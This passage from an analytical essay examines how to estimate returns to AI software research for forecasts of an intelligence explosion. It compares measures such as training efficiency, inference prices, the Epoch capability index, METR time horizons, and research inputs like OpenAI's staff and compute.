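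Most of these estimates describe pretraining. Post-training covers the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant or teach it to reason, and developers have published too little about the compute they use there to measure a reliable trend. The gains from post-training appear to be large. The Epoch AI essay cites one study in which individual post-training techniques usually improved performance as much as using five to 30 times more training compute would. In another study it cites, the first reasoning models' estimated gain on science and mathematics tests was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute.

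How much this would raise r depends on whether such gains continue. A single tenfold gain on top of the 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 would increase total growth in log points, and therefore r, by 23%. Anthropic has informally estimated that post-training improves efficiency threefold every year. Combined with threefold annual progress in pretraining, that would make ninefold a year and double r. But Anthropic gave no reasoning for its figure, and reasoning models also cost much more to run, which a measure of training compute doesn't include.

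Some useful inventions barely change the number of FLOP needed for training. FlashAttention rearranges a Transformer's calculations so that chips finish the same number of operations sooner. Other methods make training less likely to fail partway through. Gundlach and colleagues note that several of the changes with small effects in their experiments are valuable because they prevent such failures. A company that loses fewer training runs can do more research with the same chips, although its measured training efficiency has hardly changed.

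The metric also fails when the older method stops improving before it reaches the new level of performance. Training efficiency compares the compute that two methods need for the same result, and here no amount of compute is enough for the older one, so the efficiency gain is infinite or undefined. Analysts therefore have to choose a level that both methods can reach, which excludes any ability that only the newer one has.

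A raw language model continues whatever text it receives, while an instruction-tuned one is trained to do what the user asks. If an analyst compared how much compute each needs to reach a given loss on web text, the instruction-tuned model might show no gain, or even do worse. The researchers who developed instruction tuning would still count towards research effort, so the estimate of r would include their work but not its benefit.

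## Inference efficiency and price as the output

Inference means running a finished model, and inference efficiency is the inverse of the compute a model needs to perform a task at a fixed level of performance. Chan and colleagues consider it the measure of software quality that corresponds most directly to the size of an automated research workforce. They note that the estimates of r available to them used training efficiency instead, and that nobody knows how similar the returns are under the two measures.

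### From running costs to AI researchers

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The number of AI researchers that a stock of chips can run is

AI researchers = compute available per day ÷ (compute per token × tokens per day of research)

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models generated an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues treat that many tokens as one researcher's work for a day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million AI researchers. They say this estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and they assume that an AI system with an expert's abilities would cost about as much to run as current systems do.

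Halving either the compute per token or the number of tokens that a day of research takes would raise this to 40 million, so φ is 1 for inference efficiency and the usual threshold for r applies. This holds only if the gain applies to research tasks and leaves the quality of the work unchanged.

### How fast prices have fallen

Developers rarely publish how much compute their models use to answer a question, so most of the evidence comes from prices. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI (2025) tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match scores leading models had reached on six benchmarks. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell 40-fold a year.

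The fastest fall, about 900-fold a year, was in the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond. It is based on four models released within seven months of 2024, during which the lowest price fell about 60-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens. The yearly figure extrapolates that pace for another five months. It also depends heavily on the last model, Phi 4. A trend line through the other three falls only about 30-fold a year.

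David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimate that the price of AI is falling about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, September 2026).

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found slower declines in *The Price of Progress*. They multiplied token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, then estimated how quickly the total cost of reaching a given score fell. The cost dropped 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on competition mathematics and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software.

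They give three reasons for the difference from Cottier's results: they counted tokens, had many more models per benchmark, and left out the earliest years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. The last reason fits poorly with Epoch AI's data, in which the median rate of price decline rises from 50-fold to 200-fold a year when only models from 2024 onwards are included.

### What a price contains

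The price of a task is the product of three things:

price = compute per task × cost of a unit of compute × markup

Only compute per task affects how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. Suppose the price of a task falls 12-fold in a year because the task takes a third of the compute, each unit of compute costs half as much, and the seller halves its markup. The same chips can then run three times as many researchers, not 12 times as many.

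The performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Markups are harder to observe. Cottier and his co-authors found no clear evidence that shrinking profit margins explain the price falls, although they did not model margins. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that competition caused a sudden drop in the price of proprietary models with middling scores on GPQA Diamond, because models that anyone can download had no such drop.

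*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) similarly divides the price of inference into compute per dollar and performance per parameter. It calls the rate of algorithmic progress in inference an open question. Direct estimates of how fast better training raises performance per parameter are about a tenth of the growth that Epoch AI's prices imply, which suggests that the prices reflect much besides better training methods.

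### Trading training compute for inference compute

Developers can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training it. In overtraining, they train a small model on far more text than they would use if they were minimizing the training compute needed to reach the same performance. This increases training compute but reduces the compute needed for each token the model later generates. Distilling a small model from a large one also relies on compute that developers have already used to train the large one.

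Tadepalli cites an estimate by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson that a tenfold cut in inference compute requires roughly 10 to 100 times as much training compute. If training a model originally takes 1 unit of compute and running it over its lifetime takes R units, then after this trade training takes 10 to 100 units and running takes R/10. Total compute falls if R is above 10 when training compute rises tenfold, or above 110 when it rises a hundredfold, so the trade suits a company that runs one model on a very large scale.

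This trade requires no new ideas, but in a price series it looks like a tenfold improvement in software. Epoch AI reports that the training compute of frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If developers had put increases of that size entirely into overtraining, inference compute at fixed performance would have fallen 2.2-fold to 5-fold a year. But much of the extra compute went into making models more capable, and developers can shrink a model only so far. Still, growing training budgets could explain a substantial part of the fall in prices, and that part of the fall would end if hardware stopped growing.

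Overtraining also lowers measured training efficiency, because the model uses more training compute than its score requires, but it raises measured inference efficiency. Chan and colleagues want a measure of software quality that includes both, but nobody has yet worked out how to weigh the two against each other.

### Separating out the software

To isolate software progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Any cloud company can sell access to such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching a given score fell 4.6-fold a year with these models, compared with 5.3-fold for all models. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference, a factor of about 1.15, to shrinking margins on proprietary models.

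After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they estimated a software gain of 3.22-fold a year (90% interval: 1.54 to 6.75). The figure for the mathematics benchmark was almost the same, at 3.28. Their definition of software progress is broad and includes distillation, so these figures still include gains that came from using training compute.

The hardware adjustment seems to contain a small mistake. The cited source reports that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, which calls for dividing by 1.3 and would give a 3.54-fold software gain. The paper treats this as a 30% fall in cost, which amounts to dividing by 1.43. Epoch AI's newer figure of 49% would give a 3.09-fold gain. All three results are close to 3.

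A bigger problem is that these hardware figures count only arithmetic operations, while inference also depends on a chip's memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long, multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. If chips had improved the same way during the period Gundlach and colleagues studied, the software gain would be only about 1.7-fold a year. The two periods differ, so this is a rough indication of how large the error could be.

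The estimate of 3.22 also comes from a small sample of 35 price observations over 19 months, in which a model whose price changed counts more than once. The sample includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, which builds some price decline into the data. With every open-weight model included, the software component is 0.85-fold a year (interval 0.43 to 1.70), meaning the compute needed for a given score rose slightly. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were aiming for something else, such as speed or other abilities. A laboratory would presumably run its AI researchers on the most efficient model that could do the work, so the narrower sample is more relevant to takeoff.

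### Returns from raw and adjusted prices

The table divides each rate by research effort that triples every year, as in the previous section.

| Output | Yearly gain | r |
|---|---|---|
| Raw price, GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond | 900-fold | 6.2 |
| Raw price, median of the 2025 estimates | 50-fold | 3.6 |
| Raw price, 2026 estimate | 13-fold | 2.3 |
| Cost of GPQA Diamond, all models | 5.3-fold | 1.5 |
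| Cost of GPQA Diamond, open-weight models | 4.6-fold | 1.4 |
| The same, without hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 1.1 |
| The same, if chips also became 1.8 times better at inference | 1.7-fold | 0.5 |

An analyst who used the raw price as the output would forecast rapid acceleration under full automation. The adjusted figure of 3.2-fold gives an r of 1.1, very close to the threshold, with a 90% interval of 0.4 to 1.7. Assuming slower growth in research effort would raise every value of r. Tadepalli, who bases his efficiency return largely on this estimate, uses growth in laboratory staff of 0.86 log points a year, which would raise the adjusted r from 1.1 to 1.4.

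The choice also affects estimates of timing. Chan and colleagues write that the current pace of efficiency improvements would expand a fully automated workforce 100-fold "over months or years". They use Epoch AI's raw prices, though they acknowledge that some of the decline came from hardware. A 100-fold expansion takes eight months if efficiency improves 900-fold a year, about two years at 9-fold, and almost four years at 3.2-fold.

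### Longer answers

Newer models often reach higher scores by generating more tokens. Reasoning models generate many intermediate steps before they answer, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models' responses to benchmark questions were getting longer over time. The price per token doesn't reflect how many tokens a model uses. If compute per token halves but a model uses six times as many tokens, each task takes three times as much compute, and the same chips can run only a third as many automated researchers.

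Cottier and his co-authors left reasoning models out of their analysis for this reason. For the other models, they found that the full cost of running a benchmark had fallen about as fast as the price per token. The gap was largest at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on GPQA Diamond, where the full cost fell 200-fold a year and the price per token fell 400-fold.

Counting tokens gives the right cost of reaching an old score, but the best models have become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, although this rests on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. Holding cost fixed roughly halved the measured rate of improvement on GPQA Diamond, but had a much smaller effect in mathematics and software.

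Suppose a company's chips can run 20 million AI researchers on this year's best model, and next year's best model needs five times as much compute per task. The company could run 4 million researchers on the new model, or keep the old model and, with a 3.2-fold gain in efficiency, run 64 million. The new model is the better choice if each new researcher is worth more than 16 old ones. Inference efficiency at a fixed score measures only the growth from 20 million to 64 million, so it leaves out any benefit from switching to the new model.

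Higher running costs would also shrink the initial workforce. If the first AI system with an expert's abilities costs ten times as much to run as current systems, Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million researchers drops to 2 million.

### Old tasks and frontier research

The price record covers tasks that models can already do, but an automated laboratory would need AI systems that can do current research. Efficiency may improve at a different rate for such systems. On GPQA Diamond, the price of models in the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest band. With research effort tripling every year, those rates give an r of 3.1 for the highest band and 0.5 for the lowest.

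This could mean that efficiency will improve especially fast on difficult research. But Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of more capable models may use distillation more. If so, some of the rapid fall may be temporary, occurring after each new record as small models learn from the large model that set it. Distillation requires the record-setting model to exist first, and it does not make the next record cheaper to reach.

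A cheap model may also match an expensive one on a benchmark without being able to replace it. Cottier et al. warn that developers sometimes train on benchmark questions by accident or use what they know about a test to guide training, which seems to have become more common since 2024. This can raise scores without similarly improving other work. When Epoch AI tried six models on its own work in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of employees, even though two lead its capability index.

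SWE-bench Verified is the closest to AI research of the three benchmarks in Gundlach and colleagues' study, but it has the weakest data. The estimated 4.7-fold yearly fall in cost is based on 13 observations, and its 90% interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of nearly 50%. Almost all of the models were proprietary, so the study could not estimate a separate rate for open-weight models. If inference efficiency at research had grown half as fast in log points as it did on GPQA Diamond, φ for the GPQA measure would be 0.5. Acceleration would then require an r above 2, but the adjusted prices imply an r of only 1.1.

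## Benchmark scores, capability indices and time horizons as the output

Training efficiency and inference efficiency both hold performance fixed and track the decline in the resources needed to reach it. Neither captures the gain when a new model can do something that no earlier model could do with any amount of resources. Analysts can instead measure output by what models can do, using the score on a single benchmark, an index that combines many benchmarks, or the length of the tasks that models complete. Since r compares the proportional growth of output with that of research effort, a capability measure can give a meaningful r only if it makes sense to say that the measure has doubled.

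### Percentage scores

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly, so it cannot rise above 100%. Ho and colleagues note that most AI benchmarks saturate within years, and some within months, leaving almost no room to record further improvement.

Suppose the best score on a set of very hard mathematics problems rises from 5% to 98% in a year, which is 4.3 doublings. If research effort tripled every year, as in the previous sections, r would be 2.7. The score could then grow by only another 2%, or 0.03 doublings. If the first model with a perfect score came out a year later, the estimate of r would fall to 0.02 for that year, however much better the model was at mathematics, because the test had no harder questions on which the model could show its improvement.

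One way to avoid the upper limit is to convert the score into a quantity that can keep growing, such as the inverse of the error rate or the odds of a correct answer, but the choice of conversion changes r.

| Output | Start of the year | End of the year | Growth | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5% | 98% | 20-fold | 2.7 |
| Inverse of the error rate | 1.05 | 50 | 48-fold | 3.5 |
| Odds of a correct answer | 0.05 | 49 | 930-fold | 6.2 |

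The conversions also become unreliable near the top of the scale, where a few questions determine the result. If 2% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 98%, and its measured error rate can't improve. The bottom of the scale has a similar problem because a model that guesses on four-option questions scores about 25%. A rise from 25% to 50% therefore looks like one doubling even if the first model knew nothing.

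Tamay Besiroglu used benchmark results as the output in his 2020 Cambridge dissertation, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, which applied Bloom and colleagues' question to machine learning. He estimated research effort in computer vision, language processing and machine learning on graphs, compared it with progress on benchmarks, and used a statistical model to estimate research productivity. He had 56 measures of progress for computer vision alone. The economist Matt Clancy reports in his newsletter, *What's New Under the Sun*, that research effort in vision rose about tenfold but progress did not speed up, because improvement per researcher fell. Besiroglu found the same pattern in the other two fields.

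Using many benchmarks makes this result less sensitive to the saturation of any one of them, and the result is reasonable evidence that β is above 0. It is much weaker evidence about r, because r depends on whether progress is measured by accuracy or error rate. Suppose that accuracy on a typical vision benchmark rose from 60% to 90% while research effort rose tenfold. Dividing the log change in accuracy by the log change in effort gives an r of 0.18. The same calculation with the error rate, which fell from 40% to 10%, gives 0.60. Besiroglu's later studies with Ege Erdil and Anson Ho measured AI progress mainly by compute efficiency, which isn't capped at 100% as accuracy is.

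### How Epoch AI fits a capability index

A capability index gets around saturation by linking easy benchmarks to harder ones. Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a model scores 50% when the two are equal. The slope α is high if the questions are of similar difficulty, because scores then rise from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of capability.

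Rearranging the formula gives

ln(odds of a correct answer) = α(C − D)

Each benchmark covers a limited range of capability and has its own zero and unit. Scores from models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to place the benchmarks on a common scale. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models, each with results on at least four benchmarks. They estimated the model capabilities, benchmark difficulties and benchmark slopes that best reproduced those scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same method to newer data, with a different scale.

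Many sets of values fit equally well. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D, and therefore every predicted score, unchanged. Multiplying all capabilities and difficulties by 10 and dividing all slopes by 10 also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues choose one set of values by fixing the difficulty of one benchmark at 0 and its slope at 1. They use WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

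On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, released about 2.4 years later, has 2.65. The table shows how the growth ratio changes if the scale's zero point is moved.

| Where the zero is | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Ratio | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units below WinoGrande's difficulty | 11.60 | 12.65 | 1.09 | 0.03 |
| WinoGrande's difficulty | 1.60 | 2.65 | 1.66 | 0.2 |
| Claude 2.0's capability | 0.20 | 1.25 | 6.3 | 0.7 |
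| Just below GPT-4's capability | 0.05 | 1.10 | 22 | 1.2 |

All four versions predict the same score for every model on every benchmark, so benchmark data cannot distinguish between them. A growth ratio computed from index points is therefore meaningless, and so is the r calculated from it.

Temperature in degrees Celsius has the same limitation: 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, although a rise of 10 degrees is twice as large as a rise of 5. Differences on the index can also be compared. The best models gained 0.55 units a year on average, and when Ho and colleagues allowed one change in the trend's slope, the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in about April 2024. That near-doubling doesn't depend on where the zero is set. However, it is weak evidence of a real acceleration, because their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

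Comparing differences also relies on the S-shaped curve being right. A curve of another shape could stretch some parts of the scale and compress others, and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well. The choice of benchmarks seems to matter less. When the researchers dropped benchmarks at random, the yearly gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of cases. They found little evidence that developers had trained their models towards particular tests. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on benchmarks for which developers publish results, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large.

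Taking the exponential of the index, e^C, makes r independent of where the index's zero is set, but r still depends on the index's unit. If Ho and colleagues had given WinoGrande a slope of 0.1 instead of 1, every capability score would be ten times as large, and r measured with e^C would be ten times as high.

### Separating software from compute

Part of the yearly gain of 0.55 units came from larger training runs, but an estimate of r for software should include only the gain from software. Ho and colleagues separate the two with the equation

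C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the effect of compute on capability, and b is the quality of the software. To estimate k, they looked within three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation contains models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same methods and data, so differences in capability within it should come from compute. The average k was 0.168, which means that doubling compute adds about 0.12 units.

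They then subtracted k ln F from the capability of each leading model to get b, which rose by 0.30 units a year, leaving 0.25 for compute. Software therefore accounts for about 54% of the growth in capability, and this share would be the same if the index had a different zero or unit. As a check, the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI reports would add 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units.

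The share depends on k, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three generations. Software contributed 0.40 units a year at the lowest value and 0.26 at the highest. Estimating k from all models at once gives 0.22 and lowers software's contribution to 0.21. But newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so this estimate of k probably includes some of the effect of better software. Taking statistical error into account as well, Ho and colleagues estimate that software contributed between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year.

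A gain of 0.30 units in C multiplies e^C by 1.35. If research effort tripled over the year, r would be 0.27 on the WinoGrande scale. Measuring the same software progress by training efficiency gives an r of 1.6, so the lower figure is not evidence of lower returns.

A single index also combines abilities that matter for AI research with others that don't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real software, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Two models with the same index score could therefore add very different amounts of research labour.

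### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in hours of human work. It has a suite of software and research tasks, and for many of them it timed skilled professionals doing the work. The Time Horizon 1.1 release of January 2026 includes 96 tasks with lengths measured this way. METR runs AI models on the tasks and fits a curve for each model:

probability of success = σ(s × (ln h − ln t))

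Here t is the time the task takes a skilled human, s is how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If a model's horizon were two hours and s were 1, it would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The equation has the same form as the one behind the capability index, with ln t in place of D. The index derives difficulty from the models' scores, whereas METR measures it by how long a task takes humans. This gives the horizon a true zero. Four hours is twice as long as two hours in any unit, so a proportional growth rate makes sense.

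Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR found in 2025 that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Tadepalli, writing in October 2026, uses the updated figures from Time Horizon 1.1:

| Period | Doubling time | 95% interval | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 162–223 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 days | 6.9-fold |

Requiring a higher success rate shortens the time horizon but seems to leave its growth rate unchanged. Kwa and colleagues found the same doubling time at an 80% success rate as at 50%.

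The suite still has to contain tasks that are hard for the models. If a model completes nearly all the tasks, METR has to extrapolate to find the task length at which the model would fail half the time. Human completion times are also only a rough measure of difficulty, because someone who knows a piece of software well can fix it much faster than a newcomer.

The horizon also offers a way to convert index points into a more familiar unit. Ho and colleagues found that

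horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

fits the models that have both measurements fairly well, with an R² of 0.85. It gives GPT-4 a horizon of about four minutes and GPT-5 one of about three hours. Under this conversion, software's 0.30 units a year multiply the horizon by 3.0, so r is 1.0 if research effort tripled. This is 3.69 times the value of 0.27 measured with e^C, because the horizon is proportional to e^C raised to the power 3.69.

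### Why doubling the horizon need not double research

The time horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, not the amount of research it can do. Tadepalli cites a model by Toby Ord that helps relate the two, in which a system has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human-equivalent work. A system with a two-hour horizon would then complete 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and about 6% of eight-hour tasks.

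Suppose a laboratory's research consists entirely of eight-hour tasks, failures are easy to spot, and every attempt uses the same amount of compute. The laboratory can then have its AI systems retry each task until an attempt succeeds.

| Horizon | Chance of success | Attempts per finished task | Gain in output from doubling the horizon | φ over that doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 6% | 16 | 4-fold | 2 |
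| 4 hours | 25% | 4 | 2-fold | 1 |
| 8 hours | 50% | 2 | 1.4-fold | 0.5 |
| 16 hours | 71% | 1.4 | 1.2-fold | 0.25 |

Increasing the time horizon from two hours to four is as good as having four times as many AI researchers, while increasing it from 16 hours to 32 is only as good as having about a fifth more. An r of 1.2 measured with the time horizon would be more than enough for acceleration in the first two rows of the table, but too low in the last two.

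Real research includes tasks of many lengths, so φ would change more gradually. Longer horizons would also let AI do week-long and month-long projects, which could keep φ high. Tadepalli accounts for this by estimating how research work is spread across task lengths and converting horizon growth into the share of tasks that AI can do. If failed attempts are hard to tell from successful ones, repeated attempts help much less, and a longer horizon is worth more than the table suggests.

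### How much of the horizon's growth came from software

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, split the growth of the horizon in much the same way as Ho and colleagues split the growth of the index. They assume that better training methods and more training compute affect the horizon equally:

growth of horizon = ε × (growth of training compute + growth of training efficiency)

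ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. They estimated it from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share nearly the same training methods. The result was 0.454, so doubling compute lengthens the horizon by about 37%. Putting this and the measured growth of the horizon and of compute into the equation gives a growth in efficiency of 1.265 log points a year, or 3.5-fold.

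If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the middle of the usual estimate of four- to fivefold, its growth was 1.50 log points. The software share is then

1.265 ÷ (1.265 + 1.50) = 46%

Tadepalli uses this share, with a range of 31% to 71%. The ends of that range correspond to the ends of the 95% interval for efficiency growth, 1.9-fold and 37-fold a year.

The evidence for ε is limited. It comes from two families of models, Qwen and Llama. Whitfill and colleagues inferred the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them on METR's tasks. They measured the Llama horizons directly, but less carefully than METR usually does. The gains also levelled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the larger ones with too little text for their size. Adjusting for this improved the fit, but some levelling off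 remained.

Tadepalli also applies the 46% share to the faster growth since 2023, although Whitfill and colleagues estimated efficiency growth over a longer period, in which the horizon grew more slowly. If ε and the growth of compute have stayed the same, compute still contributes 0.454 × 1.50, or 0.68 log points a year. The horizon has grown by 1.93 log points a year since 2023, which leaves 1.25, or 65%, for software.

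| Growth of horizon | Software share | Yearly gain from software | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, with compute included | – | 3.6-fold | 1.2 |
| 2019–2025 | 46% | 1.8-fold | 0.5 |
| Since 2023 | 46% | 2.4-fold | 0.8 |
| Since 2023, with compute's contribution unchanged | 65% | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |

The last row is more consistent than the one above it, but it may overstate software's contribution. Reasoning models accounted for much of the recent progress, and developers have published little about the compute they use to train them. If training compute has grown faster than outsiders think, software's share of the progress is lower than estimated.

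Whitfill and colleagues assume that progress in training methods depends only on the compute available for experiments, so in the long run efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If compute growth halves, efficiency growth and horizon growth halve too. If compute stops growing, efficiency growth eventually falls to zero. A software share of 46% therefore doesn't mean that 46% of the growth would continue if hardware stopped growing.

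A forecast based on OpenAI's projections of its spending has AI models reaching a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. When the forecasting model includes human researchers, halving compute growth still lowers the time horizon's growth by about 45%.

Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is contestable and that it rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. Compute and software have grown together throughout the period, so the historical record fits both their model and one in which researchers could have made much of the same progress on fixed hardware.

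### Intelligence as the output

In most models of an intelligence explosion, AI researchers become more numerous, although people usually imagine AI getting smarter. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill consider measuring output as intelligence instead. They suggest that r would be lower, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute. But they add that greater intelligence might be extremely valuable in research, which would work in the other direction.

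Chan and colleagues' point about mediocre researchers and geniuses suggests that it is. Tadepalli similarly finds it implausible that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, though the standard Jones model implies that they would.

These two arguments are compatible, because slow growth in intelligence lowers r and a high value of intelligence in research raises φ. Progress accelerates if the product of r and φ is above 1. With e^C as the measure of intelligence, r is 0.27, so φ would have to be above 3.7. Software progress multiplies e^C by 1.35 in a year, and 1.35 to the power 3.7 is about 3. For progress to accelerate, a year of software progress would therefore have to help research at least as much as tripling the number of AI researchers.

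The tripling comes from the assumed growth of research effort, so it would be the same for any measure of intelligence. In general, φ × r is above 1 if software progress increases effective AI research labour faster than research effort has been growing. The disagreement is therefore about how many copies of last year's model would match one copy of a model with this year's software, trained and run with the same amount of compute. If it takes more than three copies, progress would accelerate under full automation, even if intelligence has grown slowly on every available scale.

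Evidence on this exchange rate is limited. Cunningham and colleagues describe effective AI labour as the number of AI researchers multiplied by a power of their capability, which is φ under full automation. They infer that φ is 0.15 to 0.3 when capability is the exponential of the Epoch index, based on Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates of how developers can trade training compute for inference compute. One extra index point would then be equivalent to having 16% to 35% more AI researchers. They estimate that r is about 6.5 for this metric, so φ × r would be between 1.0 and 1.9.

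That would put AI software at or above the threshold, but the estimate is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues note that it is out of date and combines two studies of different tasks and different generations of models. It also comes from tasks on which a weaker model can catch up if it has more compute. For a research problem that no number of weaker models could solve, the exchange rate would be much higher.

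The exchange rate may also change as models improve. On Ho and colleagues' index, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was nearly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many users found it less impressive. Usefulness for research may follow a different pattern from both. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when models were too weak to help with research. A value of φ from a period when AI contributed little could therefore be too low for a laboratory that has automated its research.

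## The inputs that output is compared with

To estimate r, an analyst divides the growth of an output metric by the growth of a research input. The previous three sections mostly used the same input growth, a tripling of research effort every year, which made the output metrics easy to compare. If effort had only doubled every year, each value of r calculated this way would have been 58% higher.

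The input should cover all the research that produced the measured progress, and only that research, over the same years. This can be impossible. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light, but better generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it. They left the case out because, as they explain in a passage that Erdil and colleagues quote, they "simply did not know how" to build a research series that covered all of these. Analysts of AI software have a similar problem.

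### Papers and authors

The easiest input to measure is the number of papers in a field or the number of people who write them. Accounts differ on which of these Ho and Whitfill used in their estimates for three fields of AI. Ho and Whitfill write that they counted papers, because more productive researchers publish more. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill counted unique authors. Ho and Whitfill's own description is the better evidence, but they also say that they used the same approach as earlier work, and Erdil and colleagues had counted authors. Ho and Whitfill's published code should settle the question.

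Counting papers instead of authors can change the estimate of r. Erdil and colleagues found that the number of computer vision authors grew by about 0.64 log points a year, which gives an r of about 1.44. If each author also published 5% more papers every year, the number of papers would grow by 0.69 log points a year, which would give an r of 1.34.

How broadly analysts define the field can matter much more. Suppose output doubles four times while a new specialty grows from 100 researchers to 1,600 and the wider field around it grows from 10,000 to 20,000. Dividing the growth rate of output by that of the input gives an r of 1 if the input is the specialty and 4 if it is the wider field. Erdil and colleagues point out that when a field is new, narrow measures often grow far faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base.

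Ho and Whitfill's count for language models covers papers that a database tags as both natural language processing and deep learning. This leaves out relevant work in other fields. For example, the Transformer uses residual connections, which carry a signal past a layer of the network unchanged, an idea that draws heavily on computer vision research. But adding every computer vision paper would include many that never helped language models. Chan and colleagues note that leaving out a neighbouring field distorts r only if research effort in that field grew at a different rate from the effort counted.

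### Staff and computing at OpenAI

A count of papers is also a poor measure of experimental effort, because if researchers ran ten times as many experiments for each paper, the count would not reflect the increase. Ho and Whitfill therefore made another estimate using OpenAI's staff and computing resources from 2022 to 2025.

OpenAI's headcount grew about 2.3-fold a year (0.85 log points), and its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold (1.3 log points). Ho and Whitfill combined these growth rates using the compute elasticity, the percentage by which research effort rises when compute rises by 1%. They set this elasticity equal to compute's share of research spending.

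Cunningham and colleagues derive this rule by assuming that a company minimises its costs, which means it moves money between compute and staff until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of research effort. Suppose it spends $2 on compute for every $1 on staff. Adding 1% more compute then costs twice as much as adding 1% more staff, so it must also add twice as much effort. If 1% more of both raises effort by 1%, compute accounts for 0.67 of that and staff for 0.33.

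OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which puts compute's share at 59%. Ho and Whitfill get about 75% when they count only research staff, include pay in shares and use a broader definition of research spending. They take the average, 0.67. For output, they use growth in training efficiency of 1.1 log points a year, which is a tripling. The calculation is then

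growth of research input = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.96

| Research input | Yearly growth in log points | r |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| Staff and compute, weighted by spending | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| Compute only | 1.30 | 0.85 |
| Staff and compute, if chips also got cheaper | 1.42 | 0.78 |

The choice of weight makes little difference here, since any compute share from 59% to 75% gives an r between 0.93 and 0.99. Including compute at all matters more, because it moves r from above the threshold to just below it.

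The last row of the table allows for the possibility that chips became cheaper, in which case compute grew faster than spending on it. If each dollar OpenAI spent bought 49% more performance each year, which is Epoch AI's figure for AI chips since 2023, its compute grew by about 1.7 log points a year. Cunningham and colleagues note that no standard price index fits AI research, because the price of compute falls quickly and wages do not.

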